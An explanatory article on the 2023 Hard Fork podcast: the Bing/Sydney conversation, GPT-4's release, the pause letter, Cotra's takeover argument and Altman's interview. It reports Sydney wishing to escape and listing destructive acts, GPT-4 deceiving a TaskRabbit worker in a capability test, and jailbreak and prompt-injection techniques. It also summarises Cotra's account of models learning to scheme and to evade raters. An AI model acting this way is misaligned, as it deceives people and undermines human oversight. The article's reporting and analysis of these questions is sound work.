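# The Hard Fork podcast in 2023: Sydney, GPT-4 and the OpenAI board crisis

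## What was Hard Fork, and what did it make of Roose's conversation with Sydney?

*Hard Fork* was a weekly New York Times technology podcast hosted by Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, founder of the newsletter Platformer and, according to Brookings' *Casey Newton*, formerly the Silicon Valley editor of The Verge. In episodes of about an hour, they discussed the week's news, joked a good deal and interviewed guests. Artificial intelligence became the show's main subject in 2023, and the hosts covered events more or less as they happened, from a Microsoft chatbot in February to the firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November.

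In *Leaving The Times*, Roose recalls that he originally pitched a three-host show about meme stocks, the metaverse and "Web 3.0", titled "Not Gonna Make It". The Times turned it down. Then the technology journalist Kara Swisher gave up her Times podcast, which left an empty feed, and Roose and Newton got the slot. They took their second-choice name from cryptocurrency, where a hard fork is a change of rules that can split a network in two. Chartable dates the first full episode, which led with Elon Musk's on-and-off purchase of Twitter, to 7 October 2022. ChatGPT came out some weeks later. Roose had already written a book on AI and had sources in the industry, and the hosts were soon covering little besides AI.

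Both men thought that audio suited a subject they did not fully understand. Roose told the interview podcast Longform that print pieces "feel so permanent", whereas on a podcast he could admit that he had no settled view and tell people to "ask me again in a month." Newton had come to think that listeners "actually like to be a little bit confused". Roose used the freedom to change his mind in February 2023, when he reversed his opinion of a product within about a week.

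In June 2026 Roose announced that he was leaving the paper, with a last episode due in August. He and Newton wanted to own what they made. *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) describes their next show, *Machine Gods*, as a twice-weekly video show and podcast that they own equally, with NPR, the American public radio network, handling distribution and advertising from the October launch.

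### Some terms

A large language model is a program that engineers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) relays OpenAI's account of the two main steps. First, the developer has the model complete passages from a dataset that contains parts of the internet, so that it might learn to finish "instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model also picks up grammar, facts and some of the biases in the dataset's billions of sentences. Then human reviewers follow written guidelines to steer the model towards the kind of answer the company wants.

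The model produces a reply by predicting a short piece of text, adding it to the text already there, and predicting again. The text already there includes hidden instructions from the developer and, up to some limit, everything the user and the program have written in that session. If the conversation has been strange, the model therefore bases its next reply partly on that strange text.

Chatting with a model does not by itself change it, though developers may use conversations and ratings to train later versions. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), an NPR report, gave a popular but misleading explanation when it said that such tools get more refined the more people use them.

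Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers, its users or society intend. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The Bing chatbot was a modest alignment failure, because Microsoft intended a search assistant and some users got something very different. It posed no existential risk, because it could do little besides search the web and produce text.

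### The relaunch of Bing

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a new Bing search engine with a chat function, calling it an "AI copilot for the web". Three days later The New York Times released *Bing's Revenge + Google's AI Faceplant* (2023), an episode with Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as guests. The episode was about the race between Microsoft and Google. Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, while a bad preview of Google's rival chatbot, Bard, had cut the company's share price by 7 percent.

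Scott had to explain the awkward precedent of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and took down within a day after it mimicked other users' offensive posts. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the hosts Microsoft had learned that "we need to really get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics", not that it should never try again.

Roose was impressed by a demonstration and declared afterwards, in a line later quoted by the Next Big Idea Club, "I'm switching my desktop computer's default search engine to Bing." His judgement of the underlying technology was sound. He told Derek Thompson, host of the podcast *Plain English*, that it was the most advanced conversational AI he had ever encountered, and in April Microsoft (2023) named GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, among the technologies behind it.

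### The conversation of 14 February

Roose was one of a group of journalists and testers with early access to the chatbot. He had noticed screenshots from people probing its limits, and on the evening of Valentine's Day, after his wife had gone to bed, he tried it himself. The conversation lasted about two hours and came to some 10,000 words, which the Times published in full.

Roose's conversation with Sydney started mildly. *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) recounts it in order from the transcript. Early on, the chatbot wrote that inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry", and that it had refused to make jokes about people's religion or ethnicity. Roose asked which abilities it lacked and wished for, and they then discussed the rules it worked under.

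Then he brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked the chatbot about its own. It immediately started saying that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and to "escape the chatbox". It also listed destructive acts, including hacking websites, deleting data and spreading false content. Twice, text appeared on the screen and then vanished. BigDATAwire (2023) reports that one of the erased passages was a fantasy about manufacturing a deadly virus and making people argue until they killed each other. Presumably a separate filter was checking the output just after it appeared.

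Later the chatbot told Roose a secret, that its real name was Sydney, and said it was in love with him. He answered that he was happily married. The chatbot replied, "You're married, but you're not in love." He tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him a sensible list of things to consider, then went straight back to "I just want to love you". Roose estimated that this went on for the last third of the session, until he gave up.

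The name the chatbot shared as a secret was already known. Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the product, and a user had extracted it by prompt injection, which means typing something that gets a model to disregard its instructions. Willison's timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* dates the press report on that attack to 10 February. The name was in the hidden instructions that opened every session, so in the most intimate moment of the evening the chatbot was partly repeating Microsoft's own text. It also got that text wrong, describing itself as a chat mode of OpenAI Codex, a different product.

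### Two episodes in eight days

In his column of 16 February, Roose wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the main problem with these systems, and worried that they would learn to influence people, sometimes towards harmful acts. The New York Times' *The Bing Who Loved Me + Elon Rewrites the Algorithm* (2023), the *Hard Fork* episode about the conversation, followed the next day. GBH reported that on the show Roose called the conversation "an extremely disturbing experience" and said that he had been unable to sleep. In its episode description, The New York Times promised to explain why the tool seemed "more powerful — and unsettling — than we thought". Roose also went on *The Daily*, the paper's flagship news podcast, twice that week, and The New York Times' *Sunday Special* (2023) brought the *Hard Fork* episode to *The Daily*'s audience on 19 February.

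On the same Friday as the episode, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn made up of one question and one answer. Microsoft said that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model" and that clearing the context after each session would prevent this. It added that most users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

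The limits loosened almost immediately:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The figures for 21 February come from Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, those for March from Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*, and those for June from Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). On 24 February, Microsoft raised only the daily limit, to 100 turns, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023).

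The New York Times' *Kevin Killed Sydney + Reddit’s C.E.O. Defends Section 230* (2023) came out the same day. The title was a joke with some truth in it. Besides the caps, Roose had noticed that the chatbot would no longer discuss its feelings, rules or programming. The hosts agreed that "Bing AI isn't sentient" but that "it's more than glorified autocomplete."

The second half of that line is the stronger argument. "Autocomplete" is a fair name for how a model produces text, but it suggests predicting the next word in an email, and keeping up one character across thousands of words is a far harder prediction task. The first half was a reasonable default, but a transcript cannot show whether it is true, because a model trained on human writing about longing and loneliness will produce such writing whether or not it feels anything. The journalist James Vincent made a related point in an essay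 excerpted in Roblog's *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing* (2023). He argued that people mistake chatbots for the machines of science fiction partly because developers trained them on those same stories.

### Did Roose ask for it?

Many critics objected to how Roose handled the conversation. Pirate Wires' *It's a Chat Bot, Kevin* complained that Times readers would not learn from him what these models are or what they can do. An essay in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on AI failures, makes the objection more carefully. It likens the conversation to improvised theatre, whose first rule is to accept your partner's premise and build on it ("Yes. And..."). If someone asks a text predictor about its repressed dark side, the most likely continuation is a monologue about having one. Roose admitted that he had tried to push the system out of its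 comfort zone, and Scott told him that "the further you try to tease it down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality.

The essay's comparison to an improviser seems right for the shadow-self passage, but it explains the rest of the evening less well. Roose explicitly rejected the love story and changed the subject to garden tools. An obliging improviser would have taken up the new subject and stayed with it. The comparison leaves out the influence of the earlier text. By then, the session contained a great deal of melodrama and only one question about rakes. That influence would also explain why capping session length was a sensible remedy.

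Some users also got hostile replies without trying to provoke them. When one person asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, demanded an apology and wrote "I have been a good Bing". It complained to Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, about past news coverage, then insulted his appearance, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

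Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, is a case somewhere in between. He tried to reproduce other people's strange exchanges by copying their prompts, and failed. He then asked the chatbot about a student who had published its rules, and told it to pretend those rules did not apply. It wrote several paragraphs on revenge, but they vanished before he could save them. In a new session he took a sympathetic tone and got it to invent an opposite AI, "Venom", whose revenge it could describe instead of its own. Thompson compared this to a video game in which you keep dying and starting over, because any web search tended to bring back the ordinary Bing persona. After about two hours, he called it the most "mind-blowing computer experience" of his life, though he did not think Sydney was sentient.

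His account partly supports the critics, since he had to work for most of what he got from Sydney. But it also shows that an experienced analyst who knew what he was doing still found the result gripping. He ended by predicting that some company would sell Sydney "without the chains", and said he would want it.

The second complaint was about language. VentureBeat's *No, I didn't test the new Bing AI chatbot last week* quotes a post by Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asking journalists to "please stop anthropomorphizing these systems". The VentureBeat reporter answered that this was hard when the tool had a name, used emojis and wrote in the first person. In AI as Normal Technology's *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here’s why*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that treating a chatbot as a person makes its misbehaviour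 more upsetting, may make users more likely to act on harmful suggestions, and could divert policy debates towards "robot rights". They blamed companies as well as journalists. *Hard Fork* is open to some of this criticism, because its hosts told listeners that the chatbot was not sentient in an episode whose title said that Kevin had killed it.

Yet Narayanan also told NPR that Microsoft's launch was "not a responsible way to release a product" meant for so many people. The two positions are consistent. If Sydney was only software, the firm that shipped it is to blame for what it did to users, and "he provoked it" is a weak excuse, because some users will provoke any public product.

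Microsoft argued that only release could reveal such problems. Scott called them "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that these were a handful of examples among a million tester previews, and that the company had not expected hours-long personal conversations. But the failure rate should be measured against long sessions, where the worst behaviour occurred, and by Microsoft's own figures only about one conversation in a hundred was long. Roose and Thompson each found the problem in one evening just by chatting with Sydney. A few paid testers told to keep talking for two hours could have done the same.

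### What stayed changed

Microsoft had taken Tay down in less than a day, but it kept Bing's chatbot running, with shorter sessions and a stock refusal to continue when the conversation turned to the chatbot itself. Other developers restrained their chatbots too. In February 2024, under the headline "The Year Chatbots Were Tamed", Roose wrote in the Times that the industry's chatbots had become much safer in this respect and also rather dull.

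The Sydney conversation also affected how chatbots described Roose. Hard Fork's notes for its 24 February episode linked to a Washington Post reporter who had asked Bing's chatbot for its opinion of Roose and received an "eerie" response. Bing could search the web, so it may only have been paraphrasing that week's articles. But in August 2024 Roose reported that chatbots from other companies had turned hostile too, and that Meta's Llama 3 had answered a question about him with a long rant that included the words "I hate Kevin Roose". He thought the newer models had learned to link his name with Sydney's demise because developers had trained them on web pages full of Sydney stories. That fits how training works, though nobody traced the rant to particular articles.

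## How did the show cover GPT-4, the call for a pause and the warning of extinction?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, although an early version was already running the Bing chatbot when it declared its love for Roose. Three days later, The New York Times released *GPT-4 Is Here + The Group Chat Bank Run* (2023), an hour-long episode that also covered the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The paper wrote in the episode notes that the model was "acing standardized tests, building websites and hiring TaskRabbits". The claims about test scores and hiring came from documents that OpenAI had published with the model, and both need some qualification.

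### Exams, and a TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's results on dozens of exams written for people. OpenAI did not train the model specifically for these exams. If any questions had appeared in the training data, it ran the exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 (its predecessor) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 (about 10th) |
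| GRE Verbal | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 (about 63rd) |
| AP Biology | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) |
| Codeforces, competitive programming | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

The jump on the bar exam got most of the attention. It was a real improvement, but the 90th percentile overstates GPT-4's performance, because the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it. Eric Martínez recalculated the figure that spring and put GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of those who passed. GPT-4 did poorly on the mathematics contest, scoring 30 points. A blank answer sheet would have scored 37.5, because the contest gives 1.5 points for each of its 25 questions left unanswered.

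The TaskRabbit story comes from the system card, the part of OpenAI's report that covers the risks it tested for. The New York Times described the card in its reading list for the episode as an account of "how OpenAI tried to get GPT-4 to do dangerous things". OpenAI had given early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. ARC's testers ran the model inside a simple program that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself.

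In one of the tasks, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

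It was worth knowing that GPT-4 could come up with a useful lie to complete a task without anyone telling it to lie. But the testers had set the task, and it is unclear from OpenAI's account, which is only a few lines long, how much they helped along the way. ARC mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate and gather resources on its own, and it found the versions it tried ineffective at this. That finding is also limited, since ARC did not have the final model and could not fine-tune for the task. Listing "hiring TaskRabbits" with passing exams and building websites makes a staged test sound like something GPT-4 had taken up.

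OpenAI also declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore had little information for judging how dangerous the next model might be.

### The case for six months

Less than two weeks after the episode, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published its open letter. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mollman (2023) explained in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* that the signatories wanted every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI work could continue. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. If the labs did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments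 to force them to.

Newton backed the call for a pause in *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, published in Platformer the day before the show's next big interview. He wrote that change could soon come faster than people could process it, and that a short pause "feels like a minor request in the grand scheme of things." He drew on his years of covering social media, where lies and hate speech had spread faster than moderators could act and slowing viral posts had helped.

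He also went through the objections. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had called the letter a "hot mess", partly because she thought talk of doom makes AI companies look more powerful than they are. Some of the people first listed as signatories had never signed. Musk was the institute's main funder and had AI ambitions of his own. Newton accepted most of this and said he steeply discounted anything Musk said, but he was persuaded anyway. That seems reasonable, because Musk's involvement doesn't make the request a bad one.

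A bigger problem for Newton's argument is that few of his examples involved models that the pause would have stopped. He mentioned a fake photograph of the Pope in a white puffer coat, a leaked Meta model that someone had got running on a laptop, and plug-ins that connected GPT-4 to the internet. All of these already existed, so a ban on training larger models would not have affected them. The column's other proposal suits these examples better. Aviv Ovadya, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, proposed "violet teaming", in which developers would bring in experts on schools, journalism and other institutions before a launch so that those institutions could prepare.

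Newton also repeated the TaskRabbit story and wrote that OpenAI had been able to "fix that" before release. The system card describes a test of what the model could do, not a bug that OpenAI fixed.

The signatories had complained that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control these systems. On prediction, OpenAI had a partial answer. Its engineers had fitted a curve to much smaller models:

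L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the error that remains no matter how much computing power is used. The engineers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. They also forecast how well it would do on most of a set of programming problems. But loss is an average over a lot of text, so it can't be used to predict whether a model will be able to deceive a TaskRabbit worker. OpenAI conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and the signatories were worried about those capabilities.

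### Pichai and Klein

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was the guest on 31 March, in The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on Bard* (2023). The hosts asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop. He said this would mean little if other companies carried on, and that "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved." He thought the spirit of the letter was good and saw it as a conversation starter. When the hosts asked whether AI could destroy humanity, he placed that within "a spectrum of possibilities".

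Pichai's objection is a standard one, that a company that stops alone falls behind and changes nothing. American opponents of a pause usually applied the same reasoning to competition with China. The signatories had an answer, since they had asked for a government moratorium if the companies failed to agree. Pichai also wanted regulation, so the remaining disagreement was over whether it should start with a pause.

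According to Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*, Pichai said the public's response to ChatGPT had surprised him. He credited OpenAI for releasing it, since people could then start adapting. He laughed at reports that he had declared a "code red", but allowed that others at Google might have sent emails using the phrase. As evidence of caution, he said that Google had built its chatbot Bard on a lightweight model and held back its most capable ones. In the same interview, he promised that a better Bard was coming soon.

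A week later, the Times Opinion columnist Ezra Klein made a different case in The New York Times' *A.I. Vibe Check With Ezra Klein + Kevin Tries Phone Positivity* (2023). He said that many of the AI researchers he had spent years talking to found the prospect of discovery "too sweet to ignore", whatever the risk. The wording recalls Robert Oppenheimer, who said of the hydrogen bomb that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. If Klein is right, appeals to researchers' consciences will achieve little, because many of them already believe the danger is real. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, nearly half of the AI researchers who replied saw at least a 10 percent chance of advanced AI turning out extremely badly for humanity, though most of those invited did not reply.

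Klein's second worry was business models. As Newton had summarised it in his column, funding an AI system through advertising creates an incentive to manipulate its users, and such a system will be dangerous however fast it is developed. A six-month pause would not remove that incentive.

Klein explained what he wanted from government most clearly in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought "We're going to slow you down" was a losing political message and preferred "You need to achieve X before you can release a product". His example of X was interpretability, the ability to explain why a system produces the output it does. Klein admitted that a strict version of this requirement would rule out the major systems of the day, because nobody knew how to meet it. It would have been a pause with no end date, even though it sounds milder than a moratorium. But it would have given companies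 a reason to solve the problem, whereas they could have waited out the letter's proposed pause until October.

The labs did not pause and went on to train far stronger models. The idea of a pause survives mainly as a proposal for governments. In August 2026, for example, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, ran an interview about "Plan A", a detailed policy plan for delaying superintelligence.

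### Cotra's argument

The New York Times' *The Surgeon General's Social Media Warning + A.I.'s Existential Risks* (2023), released on 26 May, covered the worst case for AI in an interview with Ajeya Cotra, which ran between a segment on teenagers and social media and a game called HatGPT. Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research with roots in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. The New York Times referred listeners to her written work for her full reasoning. The central essay is "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover".

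The argument starts from how developers already train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earned high ratings. OpenAI also relied on people's judgement when it tested GPT-4. It showed them answers to 5,214 prompts without saying which model had written each one. Judging only by the answers, they preferred GPT-4's to its predecessor's 70.2 percent of the time.

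A much more capable model might carry out long projects, recognise that it is in training and predict fairly well what its raters like. Raters miss flaws in code, enjoy flattery and sometimes mark down an unwelcome truth. A model that aims for high ratings will behave like one that aims for honest work except when the rater is wrong, and then it will score higher. Over many rounds, training therefore favours work that looks good to raters over work that is good. Punishing bad behaviour does not solve this, because raters can punish only what they notice, so training also rewards not getting caught.

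In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described three kinds of model that could come out of this process. "Saints" want to do what their developers intend, "sycophants" want approval, and "schemers" have some other goal and play along until they can pursue it. During training all three might give identical answers, so a developer could not tell from good test results which one it had built.

That matters more as people hand over more of their work to AI. Cotra's term "obsolescence regime" describes a stage when anyone who insists on making decisions without AI loses to those who use it. A company with a human chief executive falls behind companies run by AI, and an army with human generals loses to one commanded by AI. Competition is enough to bring this about, even if nobody wants it. By then people would be relying on systems whose work they could no longer check, and a model that had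 behaved well because someone was checking would no longer have that reason to behave well.

Her countermeasures are meant to distinguish good behaviour from the appearance of it. Developers can help raters judge better, for instance by having other AI systems point out flaws that a person would miss. They can build tools for examining what happens inside a model, so that they do not have to infer its aims from its answers. They can also test a model in situations where it seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. All of this takes time, which makes her argument relevant to the debate about a pause.

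The weakest step is from "an approval-seeker would score higher" to "training will produce an approval-seeker". Training adjusts one model bit by bit rather than searching every possible model for the top scorer, so a model that picks up honest habits early may keep them if they work well enough. Cotra's title says "likely", but in 2023 there was little evidence to settle how likely. Sydney's behavior doesn't help settle it, because Sydney misbehaved in front of journalists, while a schemer would have been charming to Roose and helped him buy the rake. The TaskRabbit test doesn't help either, because the model wrote its deception down where the testers could read it.

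She was still working on the same dilemma in 2026, when she told 80,000 Hours that the leading labs' safety plans increasingly relied on AI systems themselves. Either people check everything those systems do, which slows progress, or they stop checking and give the systems the power to take over.

### The extinction statement

Four days after the Cotra interview, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word sentence stating that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as it treats pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, deliberately kept the statement short. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the signatories did not agree on what the threat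 looked like or how to stop it, and that Hendrycks thought listing 30 possible interventions would dilute the message.

*Hard Fork* discussed the statement on 2 June in "A.I.'s Inner Conflict". The title fits the puzzle of why people who run AI labs would warn that their products might kill everyone.

Some of the lab chiefs who signed the extinction statement plainly believed it, and had been saying so since before they had anything to sell. They also gave up very little by signing, because the statement committed them to nothing, whereas the pause letter would have stopped their next training run. And a lab chief who really is worried, but reasons like Pichai, has good reason to ask for rules that bind every competitor at once.

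Critics saw the warnings as self-serving. Bender wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from what their companies were already doing, such as taking data, using enormous amounts of energy and amplifying bias. Others made a similar argument about image, saying that an executive who warns of extinction seems both immensely powerful and very responsible.

This explains the executives' warnings better than the academics'. Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the risks, so he was unlikely to be promoting its products. A selfish motive also doesn't make a warning false. The claim about distraction is more serious, because politicians have limited time, and a hearing about extinction takes up time that could go to one about biased software. But the two concerns can also call for the same remedies. Outside audits and disclosure of training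 data would help with both present and future harms, and OpenAI had just published a report that withheld the details of its data. John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, thought the warnings would be useful if they got governments to start managing the technology.

### Why a worried company builds AI

Amodei discussed the same puzzle at greater length on 21 July, in The New York Times' *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023). He had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues. Roose had just profiled the company and found dread everywhere. In a passage that Willison (2023) highlighted, Roose compared himself to a food writer at a trendy restaurant whose kitchen staff would talk only about food poisoning.

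Amodei explained why he left OpenAI in another interview that month, which Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) later drew on. His group at OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values. If both are true, powerful AI is coming whether or not worried people help to build it. Amodei argued that they should help because safety researchers need to study the most capable models, since some dangers appear only in those, and because a careful company at the front can set standards that its rivals feel pressure to match.

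The obvious objection to Amodei's argument is that another strong competitor pushes every lab to move faster. Staying at the front is also expensive. By the autumn of 2023, Amazon and Google had committed billions of dollars to Anthropic, and investors on that scale expect products. His argument therefore depends on a careful lab improving its rivals' behaviour more than it speeds them up, which nobody could show in the summer of 2023.

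Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, addresses part of Cotra's problem. Developers write a list of principles, and an AI model judges how well another model's answers follow them, taking over much of the work of human raters. The AI judge doesn't get tired and can apply the same rules to millions of answers. The method doesn't solve the rest of the problem, because the model in training is still rewarded for satisfying a judge.

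The guests in these interviews were two chief executives, a columnist who took the dangers seriously and a researcher who studied AI takeover. None of them thought that talk of extinction was mostly hype. Bender, the most quoted holder of that view, appeared in Newton's column but not in these interviews. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticised the GPT-4 system card and the pause letter on their own show, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, where Bender called a Microsoft paper on GPT-4's "sparks" of general intelligence a "fan fiction novella". *Hard Fork* did eventually feature both sides together. The listings alongside *‘The Daily’ and ‘The Opinions’* include a 2026 live recording in which Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton critics of how people had talked about Sydney, appeared with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to transform the world much sooner than Kapoor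 does.

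## What did Sam Altman say two days before he was fired?

Altman returned to *Hard Fork* on Wednesday 15 November 2023, nine months after his first appearance, with Kevin Scott. The hosts had planned the conversation around the first anniversary of ChatGPT at the end of that month and opened by asking him to reflect on the year. OpenAI's board fired him that Friday. The interview came out on Monday 20 November in The New York Times' *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman* (2023), following an update on the weekend's events. In the episode notes, he is listed as "the former chief executive of OpenAI". He had the job back by the time *The Daily* replayed the interview on 24 November as The New York Times' *An Interview With Sam Altman* (2023).

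Roose and Newton had not been able to ask Altman about the firing, but they ran the full conversation because they thought it set out his worldview and helped explain why he was "such a controversial figure inside OpenAI".

### Releasing weaker systems first

OpenAI had meant to launch the chat interface and GPT-4 together in March 2023. Altman said the company decided that both at once would be a lot for people to absorb, so it released the interface early, in November 2022, with the weaker GPT-3.5. It expected a hit, but not one as big as ChatGPT became. A year later it still had too few chips to meet demand, and in the week of the interview it had stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers.

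He called this approach "iterative deployment". He contrasted it with the view of some people in the field that a small group should build AGI in secret and then "push a button all at once". Altman thought that would be quite bad, because nobody outside the group would have had time to adapt or to say what they wanted. He gave the example of school districts, which rushed to ban ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Some months later, many of them were encouraging teachers to use it, a change OpenAI could not have learned about in a laboratory. New York City's schools, for instance, blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May.

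The staggered releases were less gradual than they sound, since Bing's first testers were talking to an early GPT-4 only ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Altman also distinguished between what a model can do, which a developer ought to know before release, and how society will respond, which only release can show. He said that none of GPT-4's capabilities had surprised OpenAI. But Sydney doesn't fit neatly into either category. Everyone knew the model could write a love letter. They were surprised that it wrote one to a married reporter who had asked about rakes. Developers can test for that sort of tendency before release too.

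### What he expected of AI

Few of Altman's forecasts have plainly failed, partly because he put dates on almost none of them.

Altman called AGI a "ridiculous and meaningless term", then apologised and said he never knew what people meant by it. The hosts asked him about a scale that Google DeepMind researchers had published that month, running from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (superhuman). The researchers put ChatGPT at level 1, about equal to an unskilled person or slightly better. Altman didn't mind the label, but he thought the rate of progress mattered more than any milestone. He also said GPT-4 was "vastly superhuman" in its knowledge of the world but bad at reasoning, abilities too uneven to sum up in one number.

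Later the hosts proposed defining AGI as a computer that can do any cognitive task a human can. Altman asked whether they would still call it AGI if it could not discover new physics. One of them said he probably would. Altman said that in that case OpenAI would not be "done with the mission", even if the system created "incredible economic value". This is a higher bar than OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition mattered because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it.

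To explain what was missing, Altman borrowed an example from Ilya Sutskever, his co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist. At one stage of Isaac Newton's life, the right thing to do was to read every mathematics textbook, talk to clever people and work through problems, which is roughly what the models of 2023 did. But "he was never going to invent calculus doing that", because calculus was not in any textbook. At some point Newton had to think of new ideas and test them. Altman expected that getting models to do the same would take new research ideas as well as larger models.

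He was right that new ideas were needed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other leading labs soon had similar models. Two years later, models were producing original mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models could not have found that proof by reading, but human mathematicians had posed the problem, whereas inventing calculus also required seeing that there was something to invent. Models have a weaker record at devising methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to find a better way of training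 AI. The stronger model achieved 15 percent of the gain from a recent human method it had not seen.

Altman came closest to giving a date when he discussed hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. He said people would eventually stop talking about it, perhaps in 2026, 2028 or 2030. Near the end of 2026, people still talk about it. His goal was "controllability", meaning that users could choose when a model sticks to facts and when it invents. He did not want to eliminate hallucination, because a model that never made anything up could not write fiction or suggest a new idea.

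He was less convincing when he said that users and companies seemed to "really understand the limitations" and were choosing sensibly where to use the technology. A federal judge in New York had already fined two lawyers in June 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since caught hundreds of similar filings.

Altman had recently posted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. When the hosts asked what he had in mind, he said the 2024 American election. He thought people already half expected doctored photographs, but hardly anyone was discussing messages that an AI tailored to individual voters. There is no good evidence that such messages decided the election, but AI has persuaded voters in experiments. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had a chatbot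 argue for Kamala Harris, and it moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect researchers had measured for campaign advertisements. Those voters had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most campaigns can't expect voters to do.

The hosts asked Altman about "A.I. vertigo", their name for the dizziness of thinking about where AI is leading. He said he had felt it badly around the launch of GPT-3, but that "you do get your legs under you." He now expected people to invent AGI and find that it mattered "less than we think", because society has a lot of inertia and people adapt.

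### Alignment, and who sets the rules

The hosts asked Altman what superalignment was. He defined alignment as getting a model to behave as the person using it wants, and superalignment as doing the same for systems far more capable than today's. When the hosts pointed out that some users want bad things, he corrected himself and said the target had to be whatever "society and the user can intersect on".

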